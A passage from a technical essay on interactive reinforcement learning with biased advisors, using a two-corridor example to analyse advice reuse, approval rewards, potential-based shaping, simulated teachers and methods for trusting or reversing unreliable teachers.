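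One precaution is to give advice only briefly. Moreira, Rivas and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment*, warn that a learner given too much advice never gets to know the alternatives. They taught a simulated robot arm to sort objects. The arm first took 900 random actions, then followed an advisor for 100 steps, and stored all of this experience to learn from later. The same proportions in the two-corridor task would give 225 random trips and 25 advised ones, so about 55% of the stored trips would go left, and the learner would have plenty of experience of both corridors.

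### Advice that persists

Some learners store a suggestion and reuse it when they return to the same state. In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, the learner initially reuses stored advice with a probability of 80%, and this probability falls with every attempt. A single "left" at the fork can then have more influence than fresh advice on a quarter of visits:

| What the learner does with "left" | Undecided learner goes left | Attempts needed for four visits to the right, if the learner knows only the left |
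|---|---|---|
| Gets no advice | 50% | 80 |
| Follows fresh advice on a quarter of visits | 62.5% | 107 |
| Reuses one stored suggestion 80% of the time | 90% | 400 |
| Always reuses one stored suggestion | 100% | Never gets there |

The figure of 400 assumes that the probability stays at 80%. The 2021 experiments in the valley show why it should fall. A learner that always reused its stored advice did well for a few attempts, but then got worse as wrong suggestions accumulated, until it could no longer build enough speed to leave the valley. A learner that gradually stopped reusing the advice did best, because its own Q-values replaced the advice and corrected the mistakes. But at the fork, "left" isn't a mistake, so the learner's Q-values give it no reason to change. It may keep going left after the stored advice has faded, because it hasn't explored the right-hand corridor.

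More recent methods also reuse advice in similar states, since a robot rarely returns to exactly the same one. Liang and Cruz's four-legged robot never reused advice when an exact match was required, but it did so more than 100,000 times when a similar state was enough. They kept the initial probability of 80% and made it fall more slowly. This helped early in training, but with a looser definition of "similar", the robot kept using advice that no longer suited it, and its learning never settled. A learner that reuses advice this broadly could also apply "left" from one fork to others that look like it, including some where right is better.

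Liang and Cruz's learner checks whether its stored suggestions agree. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, it averages the five most similar suggestions and rejects the result if they differ too much. This is sensible because averaging "left" and "right" could steer the agent into the wall. But the check doesn't protect against a biased advisor, since one that always recommends the left corridor will pass, while one that recommends both corridors equally often may fail.

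Teachers sometimes want their advice to last. In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening and Feigh (2019) describe a learner that follows a spoken instruction for a set number of steps and repeats it whenever it returns to those states, unless a newer instruction replaces it. They argue that if a learner goes back to maximising reward, it may drop the teacher's preferred way of doing the task, leaving the teacher frustrated and powerless. People who tried both found the instruction-following learner less frustrating than one that learned from praise and criticism.

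At the fork, a single "left" would send Krening and Feigh's learner left until the teacher said otherwise. A teacher who values the quiet would want that, but a teacher who doesn't know the right-hand corridor would never see the learner try it.

Broad rules can be risky even when they seem harmless. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a learner did significantly worse after receiving the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up" in advance. In a different, block-stacking task, learners improved by asking an expert for advice only when they were uncertain.

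### Approval as added reward

If approval counts as reward, it raises the learner's own Q-value for going left for as long as the advisor keeps giving it. An approval bonus above 0.073 makes the learner choose left even if the left corridor is one step longer.

Real approval can be much larger than this, because experiments often count a press of the approval key as a reward of 1. A learner that earned 1 for turning left would turn left even if the corridor were a dead end. If the advisor approved of only a quarter of left turns, the average bonus would be 0.25, and the learner would still choose the left corridor even if it were three steps longer than the right one.

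When the approval stops, the learner has to unlearn its effect. Suppose the left corridor is one step longer, the approval bonus was 1 and the learning rate is 0.3. The value of going left starts at 1.656 and falls below 0.729, the value of going right, after eight more trips. The learner then switches to the right corridor, provided it has already learned that corridor's value. If the corridors are equally long, the value of going left approaches 0.729 from above, so an ε-greedy learner keeps preferring left.

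A learner can instead use approval only when it chooses an action. Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, compared the two methods. In both, the learner builds a model H(s, a) of how much the teacher approves of each action. One method adds H to the reward. The other leaves the Q-values alone and chooses

a = argmax [ Q(s, a) + w H(s, a) ]

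where the weight w shrinks when the teacher stops giving feedback. This is like the offset in a biased advisor, except that it is now part of the learner's own choices.

Two of the researchers trained the car for ten attempts at a time, starting at different stages of its learning. When approval counted as reward, the car improved at first, but its performance collapsed within 50 attempts after the training ended and took about 100 more to recover. Knox and colleagues attribute the collapse to the way the learning updates spread approval from one state to another. Over all 500 attempts, the groups trained this way averaged 131 to 162 steps per attempt, compared with 98 to 104 when approval affected only the car's choices. Both trainers were experts, so a novice's feedback might help less.

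If approval affects only the learner's choices, the value of the left corridor stays correct, but the learner gets no experience of the right one. Once w has shrunk to zero, the learner may still go left because its value for the right corridor is zero.

### Potential-based shaping

There is a way to add rewards without making a worse path look better. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the learner moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward

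F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a policy optimal with these extra rewards is also optimal without them. They also traced some well-known failures of added reward to bonuses that don't have this form. In one, an agent that should have ridden a bicycle to a goal rode in loops instead, collecting the bonus each time.

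Suppose each of the three states inside the left corridor has a potential of 0.1, and all other states have zero. Entering the corridor then adds 0.09 to the learner's reward. The next two steps subtract 0.01 each, and the last subtracts 0.1. Discounted back to the fork, these penalties total 0.09 and cancel the gain from entering, so going left is still worth 0.729. If the learner could walk in and out of the corridor, it would gain 0.09 entering and lose 0.1 leaving, so it couldn't collect extra reward by looping.

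*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes the theorem as preserving the whole set of optimal policies. At the fork, that set includes always going left, always going right and tossing a coin. The theorem doesn't determine which of these the learner will adopt, and the potential can strongly affect that. Suppose the learning rate is 1 and the learner always takes the action with the highest value, tossing a coin if there is a tie. Its first trip left raises the value of going left to 0.09, but the value of going right stays at zero until its fourth trip right. The learner therefore settles on left unless its first four tosses all come up right. It settles on left 94% of the time, compared with 50% without the extra rewards.

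Wiewiora explained this effect in 2003 by proving that potential-based shaping is equivalent to raising the learner's initial Q-values by the potential. In the example, a learner with no extra rewards would start with a value of 0.1 for each action inside the left corridor and zero for both actions at the fork. Its first trip left would set the value of going left to 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09 as before. Since all actions in a state get the same increase, the potential can't make the learner prefer left on its first visit to the fork. The higher values in the left corridor start to affect that choice once the learner has been there.

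*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict, because the proof compares two learners that have had the same experiences. This objection seems too strong for learners that store their Q-values in a table. Wiewiora also proved that if both learners use softmax or an ε-greedy rule, they choose each action with the same probability after the same experiences. Two such learners that start in the same state are therefore equally likely to have any given sequence of experiences.

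The starting Q-values matter even if the potential is perfect. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a grid in which each state's potential is its true value under the best policy. Correct actions then earn a shaped reward of zero, and wrong ones earn less. Learning is fastest if the Q-values start slightly below zero, because the first correct action the learner tries immediately looks best. At our fork, the first corridor the learner tries would look best, so the advisor's 62.5% influence on the first choice could decide which corridor the learner settles on.

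The guarantee can also cover a teacher whose views change. According to *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had a version of the theorem in 1975, and Devlin and Kudenko extended it to changing potentials in 2012. But people don't naturally give approval in this form. A teacher who praises a left turn would have to take back more than that amount of praise by the end of the corridor.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

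A learner that copies demonstrations doesn't need to estimate the value of either corridor. The usual method adjusts the learner's policy to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible. At the fork, the learner therefore goes left as often as the advisor did, whether that was in 70% of demonstrations or in all of them.

Many programs copy only the most common action, which exaggerates the advisor's preference. If an advisor goes left 70% of the time, a program that learns this way from 11 demonstrations has a 92% chance of learning to always go left. Knox and colleagues describe pure demonstration as "all or nothing", since either the demonstrator or the learner chooses each action. Added approval, by contrast, can push the learner gently.

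Comparisons can also exaggerate a preference. If a teacher prefers the left-hand run in 70% of pairs, the Bradley-Terry model gives that run a higher reward than the other, by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A learner that maximises this fitted reward without discounting goes left every time.

### Teachers who mostly praise

A teacher's approval can change the learner's path even when the teacher favours neither corridor. Suppose the teacher gives the same small bonus for every step. If the bonus is above 0.11, a five-step corridor becomes worth more than a four-step one, because the extra bonus outweighs the delay in reaching the reward. If the learner can also turn around, it may do better by continuing to collect bonuses and never reaching the reward.

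Knox and Stone studied this problem in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014). In data from two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 people gave more praise than criticism, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of them taught Tetris programs that couldn't clear ten lines a game, and they still gave mostly praise. If finishing a task ends the praise, a far-sighted learner has a reason to avoid finishing. With γ = 0.99, a loop that yields an average reward of 0.5 per step has a discounted return of about 50.

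They tested this with online participants, who taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze with 30 positions. The shortest path took 19 steps. The robot's only reward came from the participants, who pressed one key to give 1 and another to give −1. It was given the layout of the maze and recalculated the value of every position about 40 times per step, so it nearly always chose the actions with the highest expected return. The groups differed only in the robot's discount factor, which was 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1.

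Success fell as the discount factor rose. The groups had only seven to ten people each after exclusions, but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006). In 35 of the 42 cases, the teacher's feedback created at least one loop with a positive total, so a robot with γ = 1 would have circled forever. Half of the teachers who mostly criticised still created such a loop. Most teachers whose robots had a discount factor of 0.99 or 1 gave more criticism than praise, perhaps because they saw that praise wasn't working.

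Knox and Stone then removed the penalty for finishing. When the robot reached the water, it went back to the start, but it now treated this as part of the same task, so it could expect more approval. With 107 new participants, success was generally high and about the same for every discount factor below 1. Knox and Stone describe the group with γ = 0.99 as the first known case of a far-sighted agent learning successfully from human reward.

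Making the task continuous doesn't always solve the problem. The dogs in Chuang and colleagues' experiment also returned to their starting tile after each success, yet people had more trouble training the far-sighted ones. Those dogs updated one Q-value at a time, which may be part of the reason. When Knox and Stone's robot concentrated its calculations on positions near its current one, it took a median of 250 steps to reach the water for the first time, instead of 70.

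Their explanation is that all values started at zero and most feedback was positive, so frequently updated positions looked better than the rest. The robot then returned to them and updated them even more. This could create a habit at the fork even if the teacher praised both corridors equally, since the corridor the learner entered first would look better just because it was familiar. Knox and Stone suggest starting with values near the average reward or slightly higher, but they didn't test this. Very high starting values would make the robot explore so much that it would seem to ignore its teacher.

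### When the favoured corridor closes

Suppose a door closes off the left corridor after training, so pushing against it wastes a step and leaves the learner at the fork. With a learning rate of 1, a learner that values both corridors at 0.729 pushes once, lowers the value of left to 0.656, and goes right.

A learner that has never been down the right corridor has a value of zero for going right. Each push on the door cuts the value of going left by a tenth, so that value never reaches zero, and a learner that always picks the highest value would keep pushing forever. A learner with ε = 0.1 wastes an average of 76 steps at the door before its random choices have taken it down the right corridor four times. Four trips down that corridor during training would have reduced this to one step.

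If the advisor keeps recommending left a quarter of the time, the average rises to about 103 wasted steps. The learner follows this advice and walks into the door even after it has discovered the value of the right corridor. A learner that has only copied demonstrations of the left corridor does worst, because it has no value estimates to correct and never leaves the door.

Knox and Stone ran a similar test on the robots that had learned the ongoing version of their task. They blocked the best path two squares before the water and gave each robot 100 steps to get there another way. Of the robots with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, 9 of 19 succeeded, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9, 1 of 12 at γ = 1, and none below 0.9.

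These robots could calculate routes through the whole maze, which gave them an advantage over a Q-learner that has never seen the right corridor, but the feedback had mostly taught them which steps to take. With γ = 0, a robot considers only the approval it expects for its next action, so praise for reaching the water can't guide it along an unfamiliar route. With γ = 0.99, a robot also counts later rewards and can learn that the water itself is valuable. Of the 19 robots with this setting, 18 found the water from all ten starting points that Knox and Stone chose away from the usual path, but more than half of the 19 failed when a single square on that path was blocked.

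## Running the experiment and checking it against people

Bignold and colleagues set out a general procedure for experiments with simulated teachers in their 2021 paper on simulated users. They demonstrated it only on accuracy and availability, but a researcher can use it to test any of the biased advisors described so far.

### The procedure

In the first of the procedure's three phases, the researcher builds the simulated teacher by deciding which characteristics of human advice matter and giving each one a value. The values can come from a trial with people, existing data or the rules of the task. If nobody has measured them, the researcher can build a series of teachers that covers the whole range of possible values and see how learners do with each.

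In the second phase, the researcher builds the learner and decides whether it treats advice as a reward or a suggested action, whether it stores the advice, and whether the advice changes its rewards or only its choices. In the third phase, the researcher runs the experiment much like a trial with people, except that the teacher starts fresh in every run and the researcher can change one characteristic at a time.

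Bignold and colleagues describe three kinds of model for the teacher. A probabilistic model copies frequencies observed in people, so if human teachers recommended "left" on 70% of visits to the fork, the program does too. A heuristic model follows fixed rules, such as "always recommend the left corridor", and suits cases where the researcher knows only a little about the teachers but trusts that knowledge. A stochastic model fluctuates over time within limits, so its share of "left" might drift between 60% and 80% during a session. These categories overlap, and Bignold and colleagues call their own simulated teacher heuristic even though it responds and makes mistakes at random.

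They also adopt three principles that Rieser and Lemon first proposed for spoken dialogue systems. Consistency means a simulated teacher shouldn't give advice that the people it represents wouldn't give. A specialist advisor violates this if it gives arbitrary advice in states it has never visited, where a person would stay silent. Completeness means it should be able to give all the advice those people might give. An advisor that always says "left" can't do this if people sometimes say "right". Variation means simulated teachers should include unusual behaviour and not just reproduce the average, so a hundred copies of one advisor aren't enough if people differ.

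Balog and Zhai add in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) that a simulated user should be easy to interpret, make decisions consistently with what we know about human thinking, and adapt with experience. They warn that these aims conflict, since the models that predict people best are often the hardest to interpret. An offset in a frozen table of Q-values is easy to interpret, but it can't adapt as the people who taught Sophie did.

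### What the demonstration found

Bignold and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on Mountain Car, the task with the underpowered car in a valley. The simulated teacher approved of any action that accelerated the car in the direction it was already moving, and disapproved of the opposite action. Approval added 1 to the learner's reward and disapproval subtracted 1, and each step also subtracted 1. The researchers tested 36 teachers, one for each combination of six levels of accuracy and six of availability, from 0% to 100%, and ran each 100 times. Six of the teachers never gave advice, so their learners effectively learned alone.

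The car's performance worsened quickly as the teacher's accuracy fell, with the largest drop at 40%. This is because a teacher with accuracy p gives a correct action an average reward of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, each time it responds. The average is 0.2 at 60% accuracy and −0.2 at 40%. Below 50%, the teacher punishes good driving more than it rewards it. The learner couldn't recover because it couldn't tell the teacher's approval from the task's own reward.

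When advice was perfectly accurate, a little helped a lot, and further advice helped less and less. Bignold and colleagues also conclude that inaccuracy matters less when advice is frequent. This makes sense when accuracy is above 50%, because mistakes average out over many responses. Below 50%, more frequent advice should do more harm.

None of the 36 teachers had a cognitive bias. Bignold and colleagues recorded the number of steps the car took, which couldn't have revealed a preference between equivalent paths.

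### A test for cognitive bias

To isolate the effect of a preference, a researcher needs two advisors that differ only in that preference. In the two-corridor task, both can have an availability of 0.25 and an accuracy of 100%. At the fork, the unbiased advisor chooses left or right with equal probability. The biased advisor has an offset of 0.1 and an inverse temperature of 20, so it recommends left 88% of the time. A third group of learners has no advisor.

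Suppose every learner is an obedient Q-learner with a learning rate of 1, ε = 0.1 and starting values of zero. The researcher lets each one make seven trips, then switches off advice and random exploration and sees which corridor it chooses. Seven is convenient because a corridor gets a positive value at the fork on the fourth trip through it, and after seven trips exactly one corridor has had at least four.

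A separate set of learners takes the recovery test. Each of them first makes four trips down the left corridor, so that all start with the same preference, and then makes another 40 attempts with its advisor. The researcher then removes the advisor and closes the left corridor. A learner that has been down the right corridor four times will push against the door at most once before going right. We can calculate what to expect:

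| Measure | No advisor | Unbiased advisor | Biased advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted return per attempt, before the door closes | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| New learners that prefer left after seven attempts | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Trips to the right while a learner knows only the left | 5% | 16% | 7% |
| Learners that recover at once when the left corridor closes | 14% | 91% | 28% |

Every trip earns the same return, so the researcher can't detect the bias from it. The return is still worth recording in a larger task, where a difference between the two advised groups would suggest that the advisors differ in accuracy as well as preference. For tasks with many states, the researcher can measure how evenly a learner explores by dividing the standard deviation of its visits per state by the mean, as was done for the table-cleaning agents.

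The group without an advisor matters most in the recovery test. Learners with the biased advisor do better than those with no advisor, but only 28% of them recover at once, compared with 91% of those with the unbiased advisor. Without the no-advisor group, the biased advisor would therefore look harmful. Even the biased advisor occasionally sends learners down the right-hand corridor, while the unbiased one does so on an eighth of their visits. In this task, an advisor makes recovery less likely than no advice does only if it says "left" more than 95% of the time. If it always said "left", only 6% of learners would recover at once.

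In a larger task, the researcher should match the advisors' accuracy separately on each path and at each fork, not just overall. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models teachers who make more mistakes when the two stretches of behaviour they are comparing look alike. Such a teacher could be 95% accurate overall and still be guessing wherever two paths are almost equal. The researcher could set both advisors to the accuracy and availability that Bignold and colleagues measured in their trial with students.

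### How many runs to make

Suppose 65 of 100 runs with the biased advisor end with a preference for left. The 95% confidence interval for the true share is

0.65 ± 1.96 √(0.65 × 0.35 / 100)

or about 56% to 74%. This excludes 50%, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the researcher also has to compare this group with the unbiased one. If 52 of its 100 learners prefer left, the difference is 13 percentage points, with an interval from about −1 to 27. That includes zero, so the experiment hasn't yet shown that the advisor's bias caused the preference. With 400 runs in each group and the same shares, the interval would narrow to between 6 and 20 points.

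Weak preferences take many more runs to detect. An advisor that says "left" 60% of the time would raise the expected share of learners that prefer left from 50% to only 55%. The researcher would need about 1,300 runs per group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, compared with about 90 for the advisor that says "left" 88% of the time.

### When the result is misleading

Several mistakes can create a false preference or hide a real one, and most of them leave signs in the data:

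| Mistake | Sign |
|---|---|
| The program breaks ties by taking the first action on its list | Learners without an advisor also favour one corridor |
| The two advisors differ in accuracy | The two advised groups earn different returns in a task where mistakes are costly |
| The researcher tests while the advisor is still giving advice | The preference shrinks or disappears when the advice stops |
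| The researcher tests only after both values have reached 0.729 | Earlier tests show a preference that later ones don't |
| The test always picks the highest Q-value, however small the difference | The preference almost vanishes when the same learner chooses by softmax |
| The researcher adds up visits over all runs | The totals are even, but individual learners mostly used one corridor |
| The biased advisor keeps learning and loses its offset | Its share of "left" falls towards 50% during the experiment |
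| The result depends on one trained advisor's peculiarities | Another advisor with the same training produces a different result |

Repeating the experiment with an advisor that favours right is a good general check. The results should mirror the original ones, and if they don't, something other than the advisor's preference is affecting the learners.

### Simulated users and real ones

Even a well-run experiment of this kind involves only programs. Several studies from 2026 compared simulated users with people, though mostly with people using an AI assistant rather than teaching a learner. The simulated users were usually language models instructed to play a person.

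Simulated players can behave very differently from people. *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied a cooking game in which an assistant watches the player and gives guidance. Simulated players spoke to the assistant 16.1 times per 100 time steps, while the 45 human participants spoke 0.39 times. Counting time the same way for both groups lowers the simulated rate to 11.7, which is still 30 times the human rate. Simulated players answered the assistant within ten steps 79% of the time, compared with 2% for people. The researchers think the program may have too often prompted the simulated players to consider speaking.

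An error this large in a simulated teacher's availability would change the result of the corridor experiment. If an advisor that always says "left" gave only a thirtieth as much advice, a learner that knows only the left corridor would go right four times in about 81 attempts instead of 107, almost as if it had no advisor.

Zheng and colleagues also show how a similarity score can hide a difference. They compared cautious players with faster ones and gave the simulation a score of 0.82 out of 1 for reproducing the difference in efficiency. The score compares only the gap between the two groups, which was about two percentage points for both people and simulated players. Efficiency itself was around 75% for people and 11% for simulated players. An advisor could similarly reproduce the effect of lengthening a corridor while recommending that corridor far too often.

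Unrealistic simulated users also affect an assistant's measured success rate. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, and 31 simulated users did the same tasks. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users, who tended to be more cooperative and give more information at the start. More capable language models didn't reliably simulate people more realistically. In a small test, instructions to behave more like the participants improved some features of the simulation but made it less realistic overall.

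Errors in opposite directions can partly cancel out. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) sorted retail tasks by how often an assistant succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. With participants in the United States, the assistant succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five runs. Chance may explain part of the gap on the first group of tasks, since an assistant with a true success rate of 30% on a task will fail five times in a row about one time in six. The simulation's average error also varied by dialect, from 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English to 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

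*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides the most direct comparison involving teachers. Its learners trained on preferences given either by people or by a program, called a scripted teacher. Over seven sets of simulated robot data, the average score was 75.5 with human teachers and 78.6 with the scripted one. The gap was larger in one walking task, where learners scored 90.8 with human teachers and 108.1 with the scripted one. Learners with similar scores may still differ in style, because two different gaits can earn the same score.

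### Detecting a biased simulation

Standard checks can miss faults that resemble cognitive biases. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, built ten faults into simulated users who worked with AI agents on projects such as websites and games. They tested whether three existing evaluation methods gave the faulty versions lower scores. Each method detected only five or six of the ten faults. All three missed favouritism, in which the simulated user excused one agent's mistakes and gave it warmer feedback.

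The researchers' own method detected all ten faults, but they had designed the faults as well as the method. To detect favouritism, it ranked the agents by the simulated users' reactions and compared this ranking with one based on real users' reactions. This worked well when all the sampled interactions with the favoured agent had the fault, but hardly better than chance when only a tenth did. If only a few simulated teachers are biased, comparing averages could easily miss them too.

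One fault, stopping too early, brought the simulated users' sessions closer in length to real ones, because the unmodified simulated users took more turns than real users. A simulated teacher could likewise match human teachers' availability but give advice at the wrong moments.

### Comparisons a simulated teacher should pass

Researchers should check that a simulated teacher predicts advice from people whose data they didn't use to build it before they treat its results as claims about people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using separate groups of people to improve a simulation and to evaluate it. For example, a researcher could estimate β and δ from advice at two forks, one with equal corridors and one where the left corridor is one step longer. If β is 20 and δ is 0.1, the simulation predicts that new teachers will say "left" about 32% of the time when the left corridor is two steps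 longer. The researcher should also compare how often, when and where simulated and human teachers stay silent.

The simulated teachers should vary as much as real ones do. If people say "left" 70% of the time overall, each person might say it 70% of the time, or 70% of people might always say it and the rest never. With ten visits per person, the share of "left" answers would have a standard deviation across people of about 14 percentage points in the first case and 46 in the second, so even a modest trial could distinguish them.

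A simulation can match what people do without reproducing their reasons. *TellOnce* (2026) compared simulated corrections of a coding agent with 357 real corrections by five AI researchers. The simulation recovered the preference behind the correction only about two thirds of the time. The best check for a simulated teacher is to change the task, for instance by swapping the corridors or increasing the reward in the right corridor, and see whether its advice changes as people's does.

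The simulated teacher should also affect learners as people do. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest running all the tasks in simulation and having people do a smaller set, including easy and hard ones, to see whether the main conclusions hold. In the corridor experiment, this would mean having people teach some of the learners and measuring the same preferences and recovery. Comparing these people with a second group of people gives a realistic target for the simulation. On a 100-point scale of similarity to real customers, the best simulated user scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7, so even a perfect simulation shouldn't be expected to reach 100.

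A simulation can fail some of these comparisons and still help researchers design a learner. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), an assistant learned when to ask questions by practising with simulated users, and its strategies carried over to people. People answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, an effect the simulation hadn't been designed to capture. The researchers suspect that people stop answering once they feel they have said enough, and propose building this into the next simulation.

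A claim about the size of a human teacher's effect requires more evidence. If about 70% of learners prefer left under both human and simulated teachers, estimating the difference to within 10 percentage points takes about 160 learners in each group. One person could teach several learners in a sitting because each makes only seven attempts, but those learners would all be influenced by the same person's habits, so the researcher would still need many different teachers.

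## Training a learner that allows for its teacher's bias

A learner with a fixed level of obedience ignores good and bad advice alike, so researchers have looked for more selective methods. These differ mainly in how much they assume about the teacher. Some only compare a suggestion with the teacher's earlier advice or with the rewards that followed it, while others need a model of how the teacher thinks.

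### Trusting advice state by state

A person can be wrong about one part of a task and right about the rest. Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022), in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, therefore gave their learner a separate level of trust for each suggested action in each state. They calculated three signals between 0 and 1 and used the lowest as the trust. One signal is consistency:

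c = max(0, (n/N − 0.5) / 0.5)

Here N is the number of recent suggestions in that state, up to ten, and n is how many of them named this action. Another signal, retrospective optimality, is the best total reward the learner has earned after following this advice, scaled between the worst and best such totals in the task. The last signal comes from the teacher's behaviour, since a slow answer or a lot of facial movement may indicate doubt. The learner rejects a suggestion with probability one minus the trust, or a higher probability once it has had time to learn the task itself.

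At the fork, the consistency signal is higher for the biased teacher. A teacher who always says "left" gets a score of 1, while one who has said "left" five times and "right" five times gets 0, so the learner rejects all the unbiased teacher's advice. Retrospective optimality doesn't correct this, because both corridors lead to the same total reward.

Scherf and colleagues first used a small grid and a simulated teacher that gave good advice in every square but one. When the teacher chose a wrong direction at random in that square, a learner using only consistency and retrospective optimality improved faster than one without a teacher, and faster than one whose trust in all advice fell over time. But when the teacher always gave the same wrong direction, both advised learners did worse than the one without a teacher. Adding simulated signs of doubt that were 95% reliable solved this problem,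 but if the teacher sounded certain about half of its wrong advice, the learner was again slower than one without a teacher.

Real teachers may well seem certain when they are biased. In the next experiment, 28 people helped a robot sort blue and orange objects into boxes with matching labels. The robot's reward depended on weight, which the participants couldn't see, so the colours gave them a false preconception. When they got no feedback on the results, they chose a box slightly faster (a median of 1.60 seconds) than they gave routine instructions such as "grasp" (1.81 seconds). Using response time to measure their certainty would therefore have increased the robot's trust in their mistakes.

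People did slow down when they had a reason for doubt. In another task, where they knew that weight mattered but had to judge unfamiliar objects, they took 2.56 seconds to choose a box for those objects, compared with 1.17 seconds for familiar ones. Facial movement was a weaker signal, and the researchers excluded seven people because of their beards.

The robot still learned faster from the colour-based advice when its trust depended on consistency and retrospective optimality than when its trust only fell over time. This is probably because its states recorded weight but not colour. If some blue objects were heavy and others light, a person who sorted strictly by colour would seem to recommend different boxes in the same state. The robot could therefore detect the bias only because its states left out the feature that people were using. There is no such mismatch at the fork, so advice to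 go left looks consistent.

### Choosing among several teachers

If several teachers are available, the learner can compare them. Mesto and Cruz let a learner choose among the five teachers they had trained to reach the same corner of a grid. At each step, it turned to the teacher with the highest total of past rewards:

T* = argmax Σ rᵢ(τ)

The sum runs over all earlier steps τ, and rᵢ is the reward credited to teacher i. The teachers had learned from different reward functions. The third column below shows what each function would give for 18 steps, the shortest trip between opposite corners:

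| Teacher | Reward at the goal, and for every other step | Total for an 18-step trip | Share of selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| High reward | 100, −0.1 | 98.3 | 1.49% |
| Low penalty | 10, −0.01 | 9.83 | 5.35% together with the next two |
| Balanced | 10, −0.1 | 8.3 | (included above) |
| High penalty | 10, −1 | −7 | (included above) |
| Conservative | 5, −0.05 | 4.15 | 93.16% |

Mesto and Cruz conclude that learners prefer cautious, consistent teachers to those who offer more reward. They explain that the learner often fails at first, so teachers with small step penalties lose less. The learner then chooses those teachers more often, which increases their advantage.

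This explanation doesn't fit the low-penalty teacher. It had a smaller step penalty than the conservative teacher and twice the goal reward, so its reward total should fall less while the learner wanders and rise more when the learner reaches the goal. The learner should have chosen it more often than the conservative teacher, yet chose it at most 5.35% of the time. The selection rule doesn't measure consistency either, since it only adds up rewards.

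The conservative teacher may not have been more cautious than the others. Its two rewards are half of the balanced teacher's, and halving every reward halves every Q-value without changing which action is best. The high-reward teacher's rewards are likewise ten times the low-penalty teacher's. Any difference in advice within these pairs probably comes from the teachers' different starting squares and exploration rates, or from chance during their training. If all 1,250 runs used the same five trained teachers, one that happened to train well could have won nearly every time. Researchers could check this by training several teachers on each reward function and swapping their starting squares.

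A running total of reward is a poor way to choose a teacher. Suppose one teacher always says "left" at the fork, another always says "right", and either route earns a reward of 1. After one trip, the first teacher the learner asks has a total of 1 and the other has zero, so the learner never asks the other and ends up with the first teacher's bias. If it tried both and compared the average reward per trip, the teachers would tie, and it could keep using both.

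### Trusting, ignoring or reversing a teacher

Some teachers are so consistently wrong that a learner can benefit from believing the opposite. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, use this idea for comparisons between runs. Their program fits a reward function R and a trust value αₖ for each teacher k at the same time:

P(teacher k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αₖ [R(A) − R(B)]))

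This is the Bradley-Terry model with a separate inverse temperature for each teacher, except that αₖ can be negative. Teachers who agree with the fitted rewards get a positive αₖ, those who answer at random get a value near zero, and those who systematically prefer the worse run get a negative value, which makes the program reverse their answers.

Reversing the answers of a teacher who systematically prefers the worse run can recover a lot of information. With 500 comparisons in a simulated walking task, a learner scored 533 with two reliable teachers, two random ones and one who systematically preferred the worse run. When a third random teacher replaced that one, the score fell to 263, although the gap closed with 3,000 comparisons. In a sweeping task for a simulated robot arm, one teacher in four preferred the worse run. The learner succeeded about 85% of the time, while a standard method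 that gives every teacher equal weight hardly ever succeeded.

The method works only if most teachers are reliable. If every reward and every trust value changes sign, the formula gives the same probabilities, so the teachers' answers can't be used to tell which version is right. Hosseini and colleagues start with all rewards at zero and all teachers equally trusted, so the first update follows the majority. The program found the right rewards in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable teachers and one adversarial one, but never with one reliable teacher and three adversarial ones, when it reversed the reliable teacher's answers.

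A majority can also share a bias. Suppose four people compare runs through the two equally good corridors, and three always prefer left while one always prefers right. If these are the only comparisons, the program will rate left as better and reverse the fourth person's answers. This could happen in practice because people do share some preferences, such as preferring routes that start straight.

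The program can even learn a preference from a single biased teacher. If three people toss a coin at the fork and the fourth always prefers left, 62.5% of the answers favour left. If the program trusts all four equally, the left run's fitted reward is 0.51 higher, so a learner that maximises this reward always goes left. The program would then increase its trust in the fourth person, whose answers fit the rewards better than the coin tosses do. That person may be reliable about everything else, but Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that one trust value per person can't represent expertise that varies with the situation.

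### Treating bias as noise

Another approach is to look for individual answers that seem mistaken. RIME, a method for learning from comparisons, keeps answers that are close to what its current reward model predicts, and drops or reverses those that are far from it. This suits random mistakes, because the correct answers outnumber them and shape the model, but if a teacher keeps making the same mistake, the model may learn it.

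Suppose 70% of the answers at the fork favour left and the model has learned to predict this. The distance between an answer and the prediction is the negative logarithm of the answer's predicted probability, so it is 0.36 for "left" and 1.20 for "right". The filter would therefore flag the "right" answers first, and removing them would make the model more biased.

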